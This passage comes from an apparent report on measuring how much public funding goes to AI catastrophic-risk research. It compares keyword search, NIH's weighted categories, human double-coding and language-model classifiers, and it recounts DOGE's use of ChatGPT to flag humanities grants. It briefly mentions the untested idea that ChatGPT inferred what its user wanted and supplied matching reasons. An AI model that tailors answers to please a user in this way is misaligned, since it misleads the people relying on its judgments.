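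Even a small share of relevant awards among those the search didn't flag could greatly reduce its recall. If Alexander's 40% is right and 1% of the unflagged awards also belong in the category, the search missed 287 relevant awards and had a recall of 83%. If 5% of them belong, it missed more than 1,400 and found slightly less than half of the relevant awards.

To measure recall, an auditor has to read some of the unflagged awards. The auditor would mix a random sample of them with a sample of flagged awards and ask readers to apply the codebook without knowing which awards the search had flagged. The auditor would then scale up the number of relevant awards in the unflagged sample to estimate how many the search missed. When relevant awards are rare, this takes a lot of reading. If readers find none in a sample of 300 unflagged awards, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than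 about 1% of all unflagged awards are relevant. Sampling more heavily from awards that narrowly failed a filter would probably turn up misses sooner, but the auditor would have to correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

NIH's Office of Disease Prevention used machine-learning software to identify research on preventing disease in humans, then had analysts check the results (Murray, Villani and colleagues, 2018, *NIH Primary and Secondary Prevention Research in Humans During 2012–2017*). Without seeing the software's labels, the analysts read all or half of the projects it had labeled as prevention, depending on the type of grant, and a random 5% of the rest. The software had found 70% of the prevention projects and correctly rejected 91% of the others. The office could tell that the software had missed 30% of the prevention projects only because analysts read a sample of those it had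 rejected.

The office estimated that 16.7% of projects were prevention research. At that base rate, the software's error rates imply that about 61% of the projects it flags are prevention research. If the base rate were 5%, which may still be high for catastrophic-risk research, the same error rates would imply that about 29% of flagged projects are relevant.

### NIH's weighted categories

NIH reports its spending using a more careful method related to keyword search. Its institutes used to sort grants by their own definitions, but in 2006 Congress told NIH to categorize them uniformly. In 2009 NIH launched the Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization system (RCDC). It had 315 public categories by fiscal 2022, according to *NIH's Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization (RCDC) System* (Cebotari and Praskievicz, 2024), and NIH has created one for machine learning and AI.

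NIH's *Categorization Process* describes how the agency assigns projects to categories. Experts from across NIH choose each category's terms from a thesaurus, which groups synonyms such as "cancer" and "malignant tumor" under one concept. They can weight each concept by its importance to the category, and they set a threshold score for inclusion. Software then searches each project's title, abstract, statement of public health relevance and specific aims. NIH doesn't publish the specific aims, so an outsider can't fully reproduce the results.

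Kenschaft and Zuckerman (2010) give the formulas in *Alternatives for Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization System*, a study that NIH commissioned. A concept in a project's title gets a weight of 1. For any other concept,

project weight = √(number of times the concept appears) / √(number of times the most frequent concept appears)

The software multiplies each concept's project weight by its weight in the category, and adds up the results:

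score = sum of (project weight × category weight)

If the score passes the threshold, the project joins the category.

In a hypothetical category for research on deception by AI, experts give "deceptive behavior" a weight of 0.9, "language model" 0.3 and "safety" 0.2, and set the threshold at 0.8. One abstract mentions language models nine times, deceptive behavior four times and safety once. The project weights for these terms are 1, 0.67 and 0.33, respectively, so the score is 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.97, and the project qualifies. An abstract on machine translation that mentions language models nine times and safety once scores 0.37 and does not qualify.

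Passing mentions therefore count for less than they did in the Cruz search, though the square root limits the reduction. If an abstract mentions one concept once and another nine times, the first gets a third of the second's weight rather than a ninth.

The thesaurus also helps with ambiguous words. Cebotari and Praskievicz explain that it distinguishes "AIDS" from "aids", and surgical operations from tactical and mathematical ones. An AI thesaurus could likewise separate AI alignment from DNA sequence alignment, but its editors would have to anticipate each confusion or find it by reading search results.

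Even with these precautions, the system did poorly in its first evaluation. Kenschaft and Zuckerman recount that a 2009 study compared its results on test data with experts' judgments and found good agreement for only a small fraction of about 200 categories. The largest categories, where errors affect the most money, had the worst results. Part of the problem was that Congress's definition of a category often differed from researchers' usage, and institutes disagreed with one another. When NIH staff settled on a common definition, the experts who later checked the results didn't always know about it.

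NIH has changed the system since then. Cebotari and Praskievicz, who work on it, report that its accuracy has improved, but their presentation includes no error rates. Experts at the institutes review the projects in each category every year. Their review should catch wrong inclusions more easily than omissions, since a missing project isn't on the list. The Office of Disease Prevention once relied on RCDC to find prevention research, but found it too coarse and developed its own method (Villani 2018, *Development of a New Method to Characterize the Portfolio*).

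Weights and thresholds can't supply information that the text lacks. NIH handles research on human fetal tissue separately because project summaries usually don't state the type of tissue. An AI award whose abstract never mentions the danger it addresses would also need to be handled separately. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) told applicants that the accuracy of RCDC data depended on their including the most relevant terms.

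Even an accurate category tells readers only a project's topic, not how likely the research is to help. *Using the NIH Research, Condition and Disease Categorization Database for research advocacy* (Torrey, Knable et al., 2020) examined 428 projects that RCDC had categorized as schizophrenia research. Three psychiatrists rated each project's chance of helping patients within 20 years, and all three rated 71% of the projects "very unlikely" to do so. The raters had ties to groups that campaign for more clinical research, and they didn't formally define their ratings, so other raters might have been more optimistic.

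## What do experts find when they read award abstracts?

A person reading an abstract can tell AI alignment from DNA alignment, and a research plan from a sentence about the research's benefits. Reading takes much longer than searching, though, and careful readers often disagree about an abstract. In its study of NSF's trustworthy AI funding, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) used a keyword search only to find AI awards, then relied on reading.

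### The FAS study of NSF's computing awards

FAS examined awards that NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research, made in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. It began with a broad search for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "computer vision" and "NLP", which returned about 1,000 awards a year. Many had little to do with AI, but FAS preferred to discard those later rather than miss AI awards. It then randomly selected 100 awards from each year, for a sample of 500.

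FAS staff read the title and abstract of every award in the sample and gave it a primary research direction. If a project seemed to have several aims, they added a secondary and sometimes a tertiary direction. Four directions counted as trustworthy AI: interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy. The other two were capabilities and applications. Capabilities meant making AI systems better at their tasks, and included shared resources such as university computing clusters. Applications meant using existing AI techniques in another field, such as climatology. FAS dropped awards that weren't about AI.

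These rules settled some awkward cases. A new method that beat a benchmark and was also easier to interpret counted as capabilities research, with interpretability as its secondary direction. Plans to recruit researchers from underrepresented groups didn't count as fairness research, so FAS avoided the mistake that caused most of the false matches in the Cruz search.

| Research direction | Estimated share of the directorate's AI money |
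|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% |
| Interpretability | About 2% |
| Fairness | About 2% |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| Any of the four as the primary direction | Usually 10% to 15% a year |
| Any of the four as at least a partial aim | About 18% over the five years |

The privacy figures come from the body of the study. Its summary instead gives a rise from 0.1% to about 5%, and FAS doesn't explain the difference.

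If the 10% to 15% share also held for all of NSF's roughly $800 million a year in AI funding, trustworthy AI would receive $80 million to $120 million, four to six times the $20 million that FAS attributed to programs devoted to the subject. The calculation is rough, since other directorates may fund a different mix, but it suggests that an auditor who counted only the dedicated programs would miss most of the relevant money.

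The study doesn't show how much of the money went to work on catastrophic risk, because it had no such category. FAS's examples of robustness and interpretability projects have little to do with catastrophe. The first stops a computer vision model from learning spurious patterns, and the second finds out which features of a résumé a ranking algorithm rewards. The 10% to 15% isn't an upper limit on catastrophic-risk research either, since a study of how people might use AI to make weapons could have been counted under applications.

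The results are also old. Fiscal 2022 ended in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and before NSF made its eleven Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards. Anyone can apply the same method to later years, because FAS published its search terms and its label for each award in the sample, but the terms would need updating because they don't include "language model" or "generative AI".

### What a sample of 100 can show

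FAS warned that its estimates were neither exact nor conclusive, mainly because they depended on individual judgment. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Suppose that 60 of one year's 100 awards are about AI, and 7 of those 60 are mainly about trustworthy AI. The share is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 22%. FAS's whole reported range of 10% to 15% fits inside this single-year interval, so the lack of a trend in the total is weak evidence that NSF's priorities stayed the same. Pooling five such years gives 35 out of 300 and a narrower interval, from about 9% to 16%.

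The rise in privacy research could be due to chance. With 60 AI awards a year, 6% is about four awards. If four privacy awards were split at random between two years with equal numbers of awards, all four would land in the same year about 12% of the time. FAS had five years to compare, so a large difference between two of them was even more likely to arise by chance. The increase may well be real, but confirming it would take a larger sample.

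These intervals apply to the number of awards, but FAS estimated shares of money, which are usually less precise. In a sample with 59 awards of $0.5 million each and one $20 million institute award, the institute would account for 40% of the money, so the result would depend heavily on whether the random draw included it. An auditor can avoid this problem by reading every very large award and sampling only the smaller ones.

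Measuring a rare category takes a much bigger sample. If 2% of AI awards concerned catastrophic risk, an auditor who read 60 of them would have a 30% chance of finding none. Estimating that share to within about one percentage point would require reading roughly 750 AI awards. With a search as broad as FAS's, the auditor might have to open about 1,250 abstracts to find that many, since four in ten might not be about AI.

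### How often two readers agree

A bigger sample doesn't help if the people reading the abstracts apply the categories inconsistently. FAS chose specific research directions instead of a choice between "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy", hoping people would agree on them more easily. But the study reports no measure of agreement, so we can't tell whether a second team would have found 6% for robustness or 3%.

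According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 research articles and marked each as relevant or not under ETO's definition of AI safety. Other researchers at CSET then labeled 256 of the articles independently, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time.

How good 75% agreement is depends on how many of the articles were relevant. If each reader marked 30% as relevant, they would agree on 58% by chance, and kappa would be (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.4. If each marked half, kappa would be 0.5. By comparison, *From text to codings*, a paper on checking agreement in qualitative research, describes a kappa of 0.67 as satisfactory to solid.

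In the 30% case, each reader would mark about 77 of the 256 articles, but the two would have only 45 in common. They would report the same share while disagreeing about 64 articles. This might be acceptable to an auditor who only wants a total, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to publish a list of relevant grants, study what they have in common, or train software on the labels, as ETO went on to do.

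Many of the disagreements may come from the subject rather than from careless reading. ETO says that AI safety has fuzzy boundaries and that some articles have no objectively correct answer. The articles were also harder to sort than a random selection, because ETO gathered many of them from safety-related conferences and collections. A typical set of AI grants would contain more obviously irrelevant projects, which would raise the raw agreement without making the difficult cases easier.

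### Volunteers judging existential risk

Readers for the Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) judged publications against a category closer to catastrophic risk. TERRA is a bibliography that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge compiles with volunteers' help. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) reports on its first ten months, to August 2018. A search for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe" had found 12,635 publications, and 51 people had judged at least some of them from their titles and abstracts. Anyone could take part, and those who judged 500 or more could become co-authors.

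The volunteers had fairly detailed written criteria. CSER counts a risk as catastrophic if it would kill at least about 10 million people, and as existential if it would end the human species or civilization. To qualify, a publication must be explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of such a risk. A paper on the chance of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone qualifies, but one on the geological traces of a past impact doesn't. A passing reference to human survival isn't enough.

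At least two people read 5,961 of the publications. Their judgments divided as follows:

| Judgment | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reader said "relevant" | 1,722 | 29% |
| At least two readers said "relevant" | 628 | 11% |

The relevant share is therefore almost three times as large if a publication needs only one reader's vote instead of two. Average agreement was 87% across all the publications but only 56% across the 1,722 that at least one volunteer had called relevant. Shackelford and colleagues counted an even split as 50% agreement, so the volunteers were close to evenly divided on those 1,722. The overall figure was high because the volunteers unanimously rejected many publications.

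TERRA's percentages aren't directly comparable with ETO's 75%, which is the share of articles that got the same label twice. If we assume that exactly two people read each TERRA publication, a rough estimate is that they agreed on 82% of publications, with a kappa of about 0.4, close to the lower estimate for ETO. Some publications had more readers, so the true figure could be somewhat different.

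The instructions could also have affected agreement. CSER asked volunteers to lean towards inclusion when they were ambivalent and to skip publications they were uncertain about, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. An auditor can't let readers skip awards, because the total has to account for every award.

Agreement was significantly above average for publications about AI, and highest for biotechnology, at 74%. This is mildly encouraging for an audit of AI grants, but TERRA's AI category centers on superintelligence. That was a distinctive subject in 2018, whereas NSF now lists "Super Intelligence" among its focus areas, so the word no longer sets such work apart. TERRA's requirement of explicit discussion would also exclude most technical grants. A project that traces how a language model produces deceptive answers wouldn't qualify unless its abstract discussed a global catastrophe,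 though adding one sentence might be enough.

CSER also used the volunteers' labels to reduce the amount of reading. It trained a neural network on the first 200 words of each abstract, then set the threshold for relevance at three levels. At the most inclusive level, the network found 96% of the relevant publications in a test set, but only 24% of those it flagged were relevant. At that level, it flagged 1,258 of 2,758 publications that nobody had read, so people could have skipped more than half of the reading and missed perhaps 4% of the relevant items. At the strictest level, precision and recall were both about 50%. These scores measure how well the network matched the volunteers' labels, and the volunteers often disagreed with one another.

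### How UK funders code health research

UK health funders have been sorting their awards into shared categories for two decades. Before that, each could say what it spent on cancer research, but they used different definitions, methods and reporting periods, according to UKRI's *Health research*. In 2004 the UK Clinical Research Collaboration, a partnership that includes funders and government bodies, created the Health Research Classification System to make the figures comparable.

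The UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023) codes each award by health category, which is the disease or condition studied, and by research activity, which is the type of work, such as prevention or testing treatments. An award can have up to five health categories and two research activities (four for large programs). Coders record the central aim of the research, not every possible outcome, so a line about eventual benefits shouldn't add a code.

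The system divides an award's value equally among its codes. A £10,000 award with two health categories and two activities becomes four entries of £2,500. This prevents double counting and doesn't require a detailed budget, but it can misstate how researchers spend the money. If the invented farming institute had one code for farming and one for control of AI agents, it would count as $2 million of control research, twice what it spends on the subject.

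The amount of checking has varied. Carter, Sherbon and Viney (2016), in *United Kingdom health research analyses and the benefits of shared data*, describe the first three rounds and estimate their costs in 2014 prices:

| Round | Awards | Awards coded twice | Cost per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004/05 | 9,901 | All | £19.36 |
| 2009/10 | 11,482 | None | £7.54 |
| 2014 | 17,021 | Over 30% | £4.75 |

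The table isn't enough to work out the price of a second reading, because the cost of the first round also included four dedicated staff and converting paper records to electronic ones, and by 2014 the funders were doing more of the coding themselves. Carter and colleagues found that coders applied the categories differently despite training and guidance, and they consider repeat coding a partial remedy that adds significantly to the cost.

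Since 2018, software from Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions, has coded roughly half of the awards. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2018* (2020) compared its results with those of human coders. For the Medical Research Council's awards, the two sets of results usually differed by no more than one or two percentage points in each category's share of spending, and never by more than about four. They were this close partly because a third of those awards had been in the software's training data.

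The software did much worse on unfamiliar material. For the UK's social science council, it fully coded only 68% of awards, and some categories' shares differed from the human results by up to 18 percentage points. It also gave health codes to almost half of the awards from the biology research council, which had put forward only about 11% as health research. The council may have overlooked some, but an informal check suggested that most of the gap came from software errors, because veterinary and farming research shares much of its vocabulary with medicine. An AI funder could have the same problem if it trained software on computer science abstracts and applied it to grants in law or political science.

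### Double coding, adjudication and blinding

In double coding, two people label the same award without seeing each other's answers. The auditor compares the labels, calculates kappa, and looks for categories where the two people disagree unusually often. *From text to codings* found that low agreement often pointed to a code whose definition was too broad, and its coding scheme improved after the definitions were clarified. The best time to do this is during a pilot on perhaps 100 awards, because changing the codebook halfway through the main audit means relabeling the awards already finished.

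Adjudication settles the disagreements that remain. The two readers can discuss each case, or a third person can decide. Discussion often uncovers a slip, such as a sentence that one reader overlooked, but a junior reader may give in to a senior one. A third reader avoids that pressure, but that person then decides every borderline award. The auditor could instead adopt a fixed rule, such as requiring two votes, but TERRA's results show how much the choice of rule matters. Whichever method the auditor uses, publishing the original labels alongside the final ones lets others see how many awards were disputed.

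Carter and colleagues allowed about 12 minutes to code an award. At that rate, reading 1,000 abstracts once takes 200 hours. Reading them all twice takes 400, and if the readers disagree on a quarter of them, as ETO's did, a third reader needs another 50. Reading every abstract once, rereading a random 30%, and adjudicating the disagreements takes about 275 hours in total. This is enough to estimate how reliable the labels are, but it leaves the mistakes in the other 70% uncorrected.

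For a rare category, an auditor can save time by checking the first reader's work as they would check a keyword search. The second reader reads every award that the first marked as possibly relevant, plus a random sample of the rest. If the first reader marks 150 of 1,000 awards and the sample adds 100, the second reads 250 awards, which takes 50 hours. Most disagreements should be among the 150, as they were in TERRA.

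This only works if the second reader doesn't know which awards the first one marked. Hiding such information is called blinding, and NIH's prevention analysts did it by labeling projects without seeing the software's answers. Auditors can also hide the funding program, the institution and the investigators, since a reader who sees "Safe Learning-Enabled Systems" or the name of a well-known safety researcher may be more willing to mark a vague abstract as relevant. Mixing the years together and hiding the dates also helps, because readers' standards can drift over weeks of work. If they code one year at a time, the drift will look like a change in funding.

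Removing names and dates from separate database fields is quick, but abstracts sometimes mention the program or the university, and someone has to find and delete those references. Blinding can also remove useful evidence. If a program accepts only proposals on a particular danger, its name helps explain what an ambiguous project will study. An auditor could have readers label the blinded text first, then show them the program name, let them revise the label, and record both labels.

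The same approach can measure the influence of benefit statements. One group of readers would see full abstracts, and another would see the same abstracts without the benefit statements. If the first group marked 8% of awards as relevant and the second marked 5%, then three of the eight percentage points would come from the benefit statements. Removing the statements would add hours of work, so a few hundred awards might be the practical limit.

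## How reliable are language models at classifying award texts?

Reading 1,000 abstracts twice takes people about 400 hours. A large language model can classify them in a day, but its accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. GPT-4's classifications matched experts' on 87% of a sample of NSF education awards when it was given a detailed codebook. ChatGPT, given a one-line question and no definitions, linked 91% of a set of humanities grants to DEI, including one for a museum's new air-conditioning system.

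### From raw abstracts to tested labels

The auditor first cleans the text by joining each title to its abstract, merging the duplicate abstracts of collaborative awards, and deleting the agency's standard administrative sentences, which software can mistake for a research topic. In *Using Artificial Intuition in Distinct, Minimalist Classification of Scientific Abstracts*, Ranka, Morstatter and colleagues (2025) used software to find the main themes in NSF abstracts. Even after cleaning, one theme was "industries government labs", which they discarded as an artifact of NSF's wording.

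Very short abstracts need separate treatment. In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to classify NSF education awards as theoretical, practical or a balance of the two. They excluded abstracts with fewer than 40 substantive words. Among the rest, 18.6% of those under 100 words needed a second review, compared with 9.4% of longer ones. An auditor who excludes awards because their abstracts are too short should report the number of these awards and their total funding.

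The second step is a lenient screen that removes only clearly irrelevant awards. It needs high recall, because an award it rejects never reaches the main classifier. Suppose 200 of 10,000 awards are relevant, and the screen keeps 2,000 awards, including 190 of the relevant ones. If the classifier then finds 90% of those 190, the pipeline finds 171 of the 200, an overall recall of about 86%. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, used a conservative screen instead, telling the model to accept only projects in which AI played a substantive role. That helps precision, but it could remove many of the awards an auditor wants when the category is rare. An auditor with only a few thousand awards can skip the screen and classify everything.

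In the third step, the model classifies each remaining award using a codebook with rules for boundary cases. Auditors can find many of these cases by reading the model's mistakes in a pilot. In Gao and colleagues' first pilot, GPT-4 wrongly labeled 38 of 240 projects as balanced, often because the abstract contained both theoretical and practical vocabulary. The researchers added a rule that a balanced project's abstract must explicitly connect the two, and the error fell from 15.8% of projects to 6.9% in the next pilot. GPT-4 still labeled some practical projects as theoretical because they mentioned measurement, so the researchers addressed this in a third version of the prompt.

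The model should also copy a phrase from the abstract as evidence for its label, as Gao and colleagues required. Software can then catch invented quotations by checking that the phrase appears in the abstract, and a person can quickly see whether it comes from the research plan or the benefit statement. However, a real quotation can still be poor support for a label.

Next, the auditor compares the model's labels with labels from people who haven't seen the model's answers. This requires two separate sets of awards. The auditor uses the first to improve the prompt and sets the second aside for testing until the prompt is final. If the auditor kept revising the prompt to match the test awards, the score would overstate the model's accuracy on the rest of the portfolio.

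The auditor then freezes the model, prompt and settings, scores them once on the hidden set, and classifies the whole portfolio without further changes.

Human labeling limits how much time the model can save. At 12 minutes per abstract, two experts need a combined 240 hours to each label a test set of 600 awards. That is more than half the time they would need to label a full portfolio of 1,000 awards, but only about 7% of the time for a portfolio of 8,800.

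When relevant awards are rare, a random test set contains too few of them to estimate recall precisely. If 2% of awards are relevant, a random sample of 600 will contain about 12 of them. A model that finds 10 of the 12 has an estimated recall of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 95%. Overall agreement is even less informative for a category this rare. As with a keyword search, the auditor can get better estimates by sampling more heavily from the awards that the model flagged or classified with low confidence.

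### A sample prompt

A short prompt for catastrophic-risk relevance could look like this:

We ask the language model to classify each AI research project by its relevance to catastrophic risk, judging what the project will study, not the benefits it promises. The label is **MAIN** if the main aim is to measure, explain or change an AI behavior, capability or use that could contribute to harm on the scale of a million deaths, such as AI help with biological weapons or AI systems that evade human control. It is **PART** if this is a stated research aim but not the main one, **NONE** if this is not a research aim or appears only as a motivation, a benefit or a passing mention, and **UNCLEAR** if the text does not give enough information. For example, testing whether a language model helps novices make a pathogen is MAIN, but using AI to design vaccines is NONE because the danger does not come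 from AI. Keeping a car's vision system accurate when someone alters a road sign is also NONE. General research on how language models work gets the tag INTERPRETABILITY and is NONE unless the plan names a dangerous behavior or capability. The model should return the label, any tag, an exact quotation of up to 20 words from the research plan, and a one-sentence reason.

The threshold of a million deaths is a placeholder, and the auditor would have to choose a number and defend it. Separating MAIN from PART lets readers apply a strict or a lenient cutoff. The interpretability tag lets them add interpretability research back if they consider it relevant. The model can mark an award UNCLEAR instead of guessing, and people can review those awards.

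The auditor should leave the program name, university and investigators' names out of the text, because they can bias a language model's labels as they can a human reader's. The model may have been trained on a well-known safety researcher's papers and label that researcher's vague abstract as safety research because of the name.

### Measured accuracy

CSET has used a different method, with two prompts, to classify research publications. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024), a language model responds to the first prompt by summarizing a paper's motivation, problem and methods in one sentence. In response to the second, it classifies the summary as relevant to developing large language models, to designing or making computer chips, or to neither. The table compares this work with the three studies that used language models on award texts.

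| Study | Texts | Language model | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 8,642 NSF education awards | GPT-4 | 600 awards, labeled without seeing the model's answers | 87% agreement; kappa 0.80 |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 58,746 NIH projects | GPT-4o-mini | No accuracy test reported | 15.9% of projects labeled as AI |
| Ranka and colleagues | 367 Chinese awards, with labels built from 2,833 NSF awards | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Manual labels for the 367 awards | Over 75% accuracy for four of five labels |
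| Aiken and colleagues | Research publications | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Random sample of unreported size | Language models: 88% precision, 100% recall. Chips: 86% precision, 73% recall |

Gao and colleagues' test is the most useful of the four for judging accuracy on awards. GPT-4 found 94% of the projects that experts considered practical but only 76% of those they considered balanced. It put 23.5% of the sample in the balanced category, compared with the experts' 27%. Identifying projects relevant to catastrophic risk may be closer in difficulty to identifying balanced projects than practical ones, because a reader has to judge how a project's subject connects to a danger.

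AI safety may be harder to classify than education research. When two people independently reviewed the 280 awards that GPT-4 couldn't classify confidently after two attempts, they agreed on 83%. For ETO's articles on AI safety, agreement was only 75%. If experts disagree that often, some of a model's apparent errors will be classifications that other experts would have agreed with.

Some of Gao and colleagues' figures are also inconsistent. In one table, the exclusions leave 8,428 awards, but the final sample is listed as 8,715. The final label counts add up only if all 567 of GPT-4's low-confidence labels were "balanced", although Gao and colleagues describe them as coming from all three categories. Neither problem directly affects the results of the 600-award test, but both are reasons to want to see the underlying labels.

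Nananukul and Kejriwal covered almost seven times as many projects, but without an accuracy test, their estimate that 15.9% involved AI could be far from the true share. If GPT-4o-mini found 95% of the AI projects and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true share would be about 12%. People set the questions and refined the categories. Their revisions reduced the share of AI projects with the disease label "Other" from 41.5% to 17.7%. This made the results more specific but doesn't show that the new labels were correct.

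Nananukul and Kejriwal counted 9,363 AI projects in fiscal 2025, far more than the roughly 2,000 NIH grants that Schoeberl and Dohmen found for a period of more than six earlier years. AI has spread quickly in medicine, and the two counts also used different criteria. Schoeberl and Dohmen relied on each grant's assigned field of research, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal included any project that made substantive use of AI, such as a cancer study that used machine learning to predict outcomes. Human labels would help show how much of the gap comes from misclassification.

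Ranka and colleagues wanted to put each award in one category, so that a funder wouldn't count its money twice. Their software extracts up to three key phrases from each abstract, and the language model adds background information about them. The software then groups similar phrases and uses the most central phrase in each group as a label, an approach they call minimalist labeling. The method worked worst for theoretical physics, which it often confused with materials science. Ranka and colleagues don't report how often the people who did the manual labeling agreed with each other.

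This method has two problems for a safety audit. The labels depend partly on the software's random starting point. When Ranka and colleagues asked for six labels and tried four starting points, only two labels appeared every time. The software also discards terms that occur in fewer than 10% of abstracts, so it would probably remove the vocabulary of catastrophic risk before it forms any categories.

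CSET's two-prompt method could help with benefit statements. If the auditor tells the model to summarize only what the project will study, the classifier won't receive a closing sentence about making AI safer. But a one-sentence summary could easily leave out a secondary aim, which the classifier then couldn't take into account.

The method's errors would also inflate some totals and reduce others. With 88% precision and 100% recall, the number of publications flagged as language-model research is about 14% too high. With 86% precision and 73% recall, the number flagged as chip research is about 15% too low. The 100% recall may be based on very few papers. CSET flagged 58,764 publications on language models in a corpus of more than 260 million, so a simple random sample of 10,000 would contain only two or three. Unless CSET sampled these papers more heavily, it had little chance of finding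 any that the method missed.

All four studies used models that are now well behind the best available. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes with the same codebooks, but they would still need a clear definition of the category.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The best-known use of a language model to classify grants had no codebook. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end DEI grants. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds work in fields such as history and literature, rated grants from the Biden years as having high, medium or low DEI involvement, or "N/A". On March 12, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting office, met with NEH's leaders. Federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) wrote in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for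 the Humanities* that neither man had experience administering grants or reviewing humanities projects.

Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox requested a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters. The prompt didn't define DEI, and Fox admitted being unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Fox and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

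ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants (91%), according to *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026). A list of court exhibits from one of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), gives the total as 1,162. The difference may come from the spreadsheet's heading row and doesn't affect the rounded percentage.

Many of ChatGPT's reasons for flagging grants were weak. It flagged a project to recover ancient texts attributed to Moses because the work would give insight into Jewish thought. For a history of plastics in American cities, it summarized the industry's influence on local officials and added "#DEI". It connected a North Carolina museum's air-conditioning grant, which would have helped preserve the museum's collections, to "providing greater access to diverse audiences".

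ChatGPT was also inconsistent. Rogelberg found 11 grants for heating, ventilation and air-conditioning equipment in the spreadsheet, but ChatGPT flagged only two of them. Its explanation for flagging the second was that the project addressed environmental sustainability. Small differences in how museums described similar equipment may have changed the answers.

Fox added ChatGPT's answers to the lists of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, received the lists without knowing that the reasons listed for canceling grants came from ChatGPT. On April 1, McDonald told Fox that DOGE had no justification for canceling grants whose stated reasons showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected this advice.

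*When DOGE unleashed ChatGPT on the humanities* (Schuessler, 2026) reported that DOGE's final cancellation list had 1,477 grants and that only 42 grants from the Biden years survived. ChatGPT had flagged 1,057 grants, so at least 420 of those on the list came from other sources. DOGE also used the NEH staff ratings and looked for grants it considered wasteful. The cancellations took back more than $100 million.

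### The ruling and the measurement problem

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The ruling permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

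The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, according to SDNY Blog's summary of the opinion.

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is considering the equal protection question, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page from the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. ACLS (2026) expected the court to hear the plaintiffs' separate appeal over the closing of NEH offices and programs on May 29.

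The ruling doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT was wrong. Even with a perfectly accurate classifier, DOGE would have lacked authority over the grants, and canceling them for their viewpoints would still have been unlawful. The three holdings also don't prevent an outsider from using a language model to count public awards.

Nobody can calculate an error rate for an undefined category. ChatGPT classified grants about the Holocaust and the 1873 massacre of Black men in Colfax, Louisiana, as related to DEI. Fox agreed, but McDonald didn't think they were. Either could be right, depending on the definition. Cruz's staff and Scott Alexander could disagree for the same reason about an award that mentioned plans to promote diversity.

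The words "at all" probably added many flags, since almost any humanities project has some connection to a culture or a group of people. The same wording would flag too many grants in an AI audit, because a project to improve image recognition relates at least slightly to catastrophic risk if one imagines the technology in a weapon.

McMahon suggested another explanation, that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. This is plausible but untested. A researcher could test it by running the same descriptions through several prompts, including a neutral one that defines DEI and one that asks whether the project is unrelated to DEI. If the model answers "yes" both when asked whether a grant is related to DEI and when asked whether it is unrelated, it is probably responding to the wording of the question.

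DOGE could also have checked its prompt against human ratings it already had. According to McMahon, Fox used ChatGPT on grants that NEH staff had marked "N/A". If every grant in the spreadsheet had that rating, ChatGPT contradicted the staff on 91% of them. The staff may have been wrong, but disagreement that large is a reason to read a sample of the grants before acting on the results. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026), the lawyer Jordan Ascher recommends that agencies use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the output.

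### Fixing the choices in advance

Even careful auditors have to choose among many reasonable models and prompts, and the choice can change a study's conclusion. For their 2025 paper *Large Language Model Hacking*, Joachim Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The labels led to wrong conclusions for about a third of the hypotheses with the best models and about half with small models. They also showed that a researcher could easily and deliberately make almost any result look statistically significant by trying a few models and rewording the prompt.

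Suppose an auditor tries three models with four prompts each and gets 12 estimates of the share of a funder's grantmaking that is relevant to catastrophic risk, ranging from 2% to 6%. The funder could publish the highest estimate, a critic could publish the lowest, and both could describe a method that looks reasonable. An honest auditor could also skew the estimate by accident, for instance by revising the prompt when the result looks too low but not when it looks right.

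Classification errors can also distort trends. For example, 3% of awards might be relevant in both 2022 and 2026, but many more abstracts might promise "safe AI" in 2026. A lenient prompt could find every relevant award but wrongly flag 2% of the others in 2022 and 6% in 2026. The reported share would then rise from about 5% to 9%, although the true share is still 3%. The auditor would need human labels from both years to notice the error.

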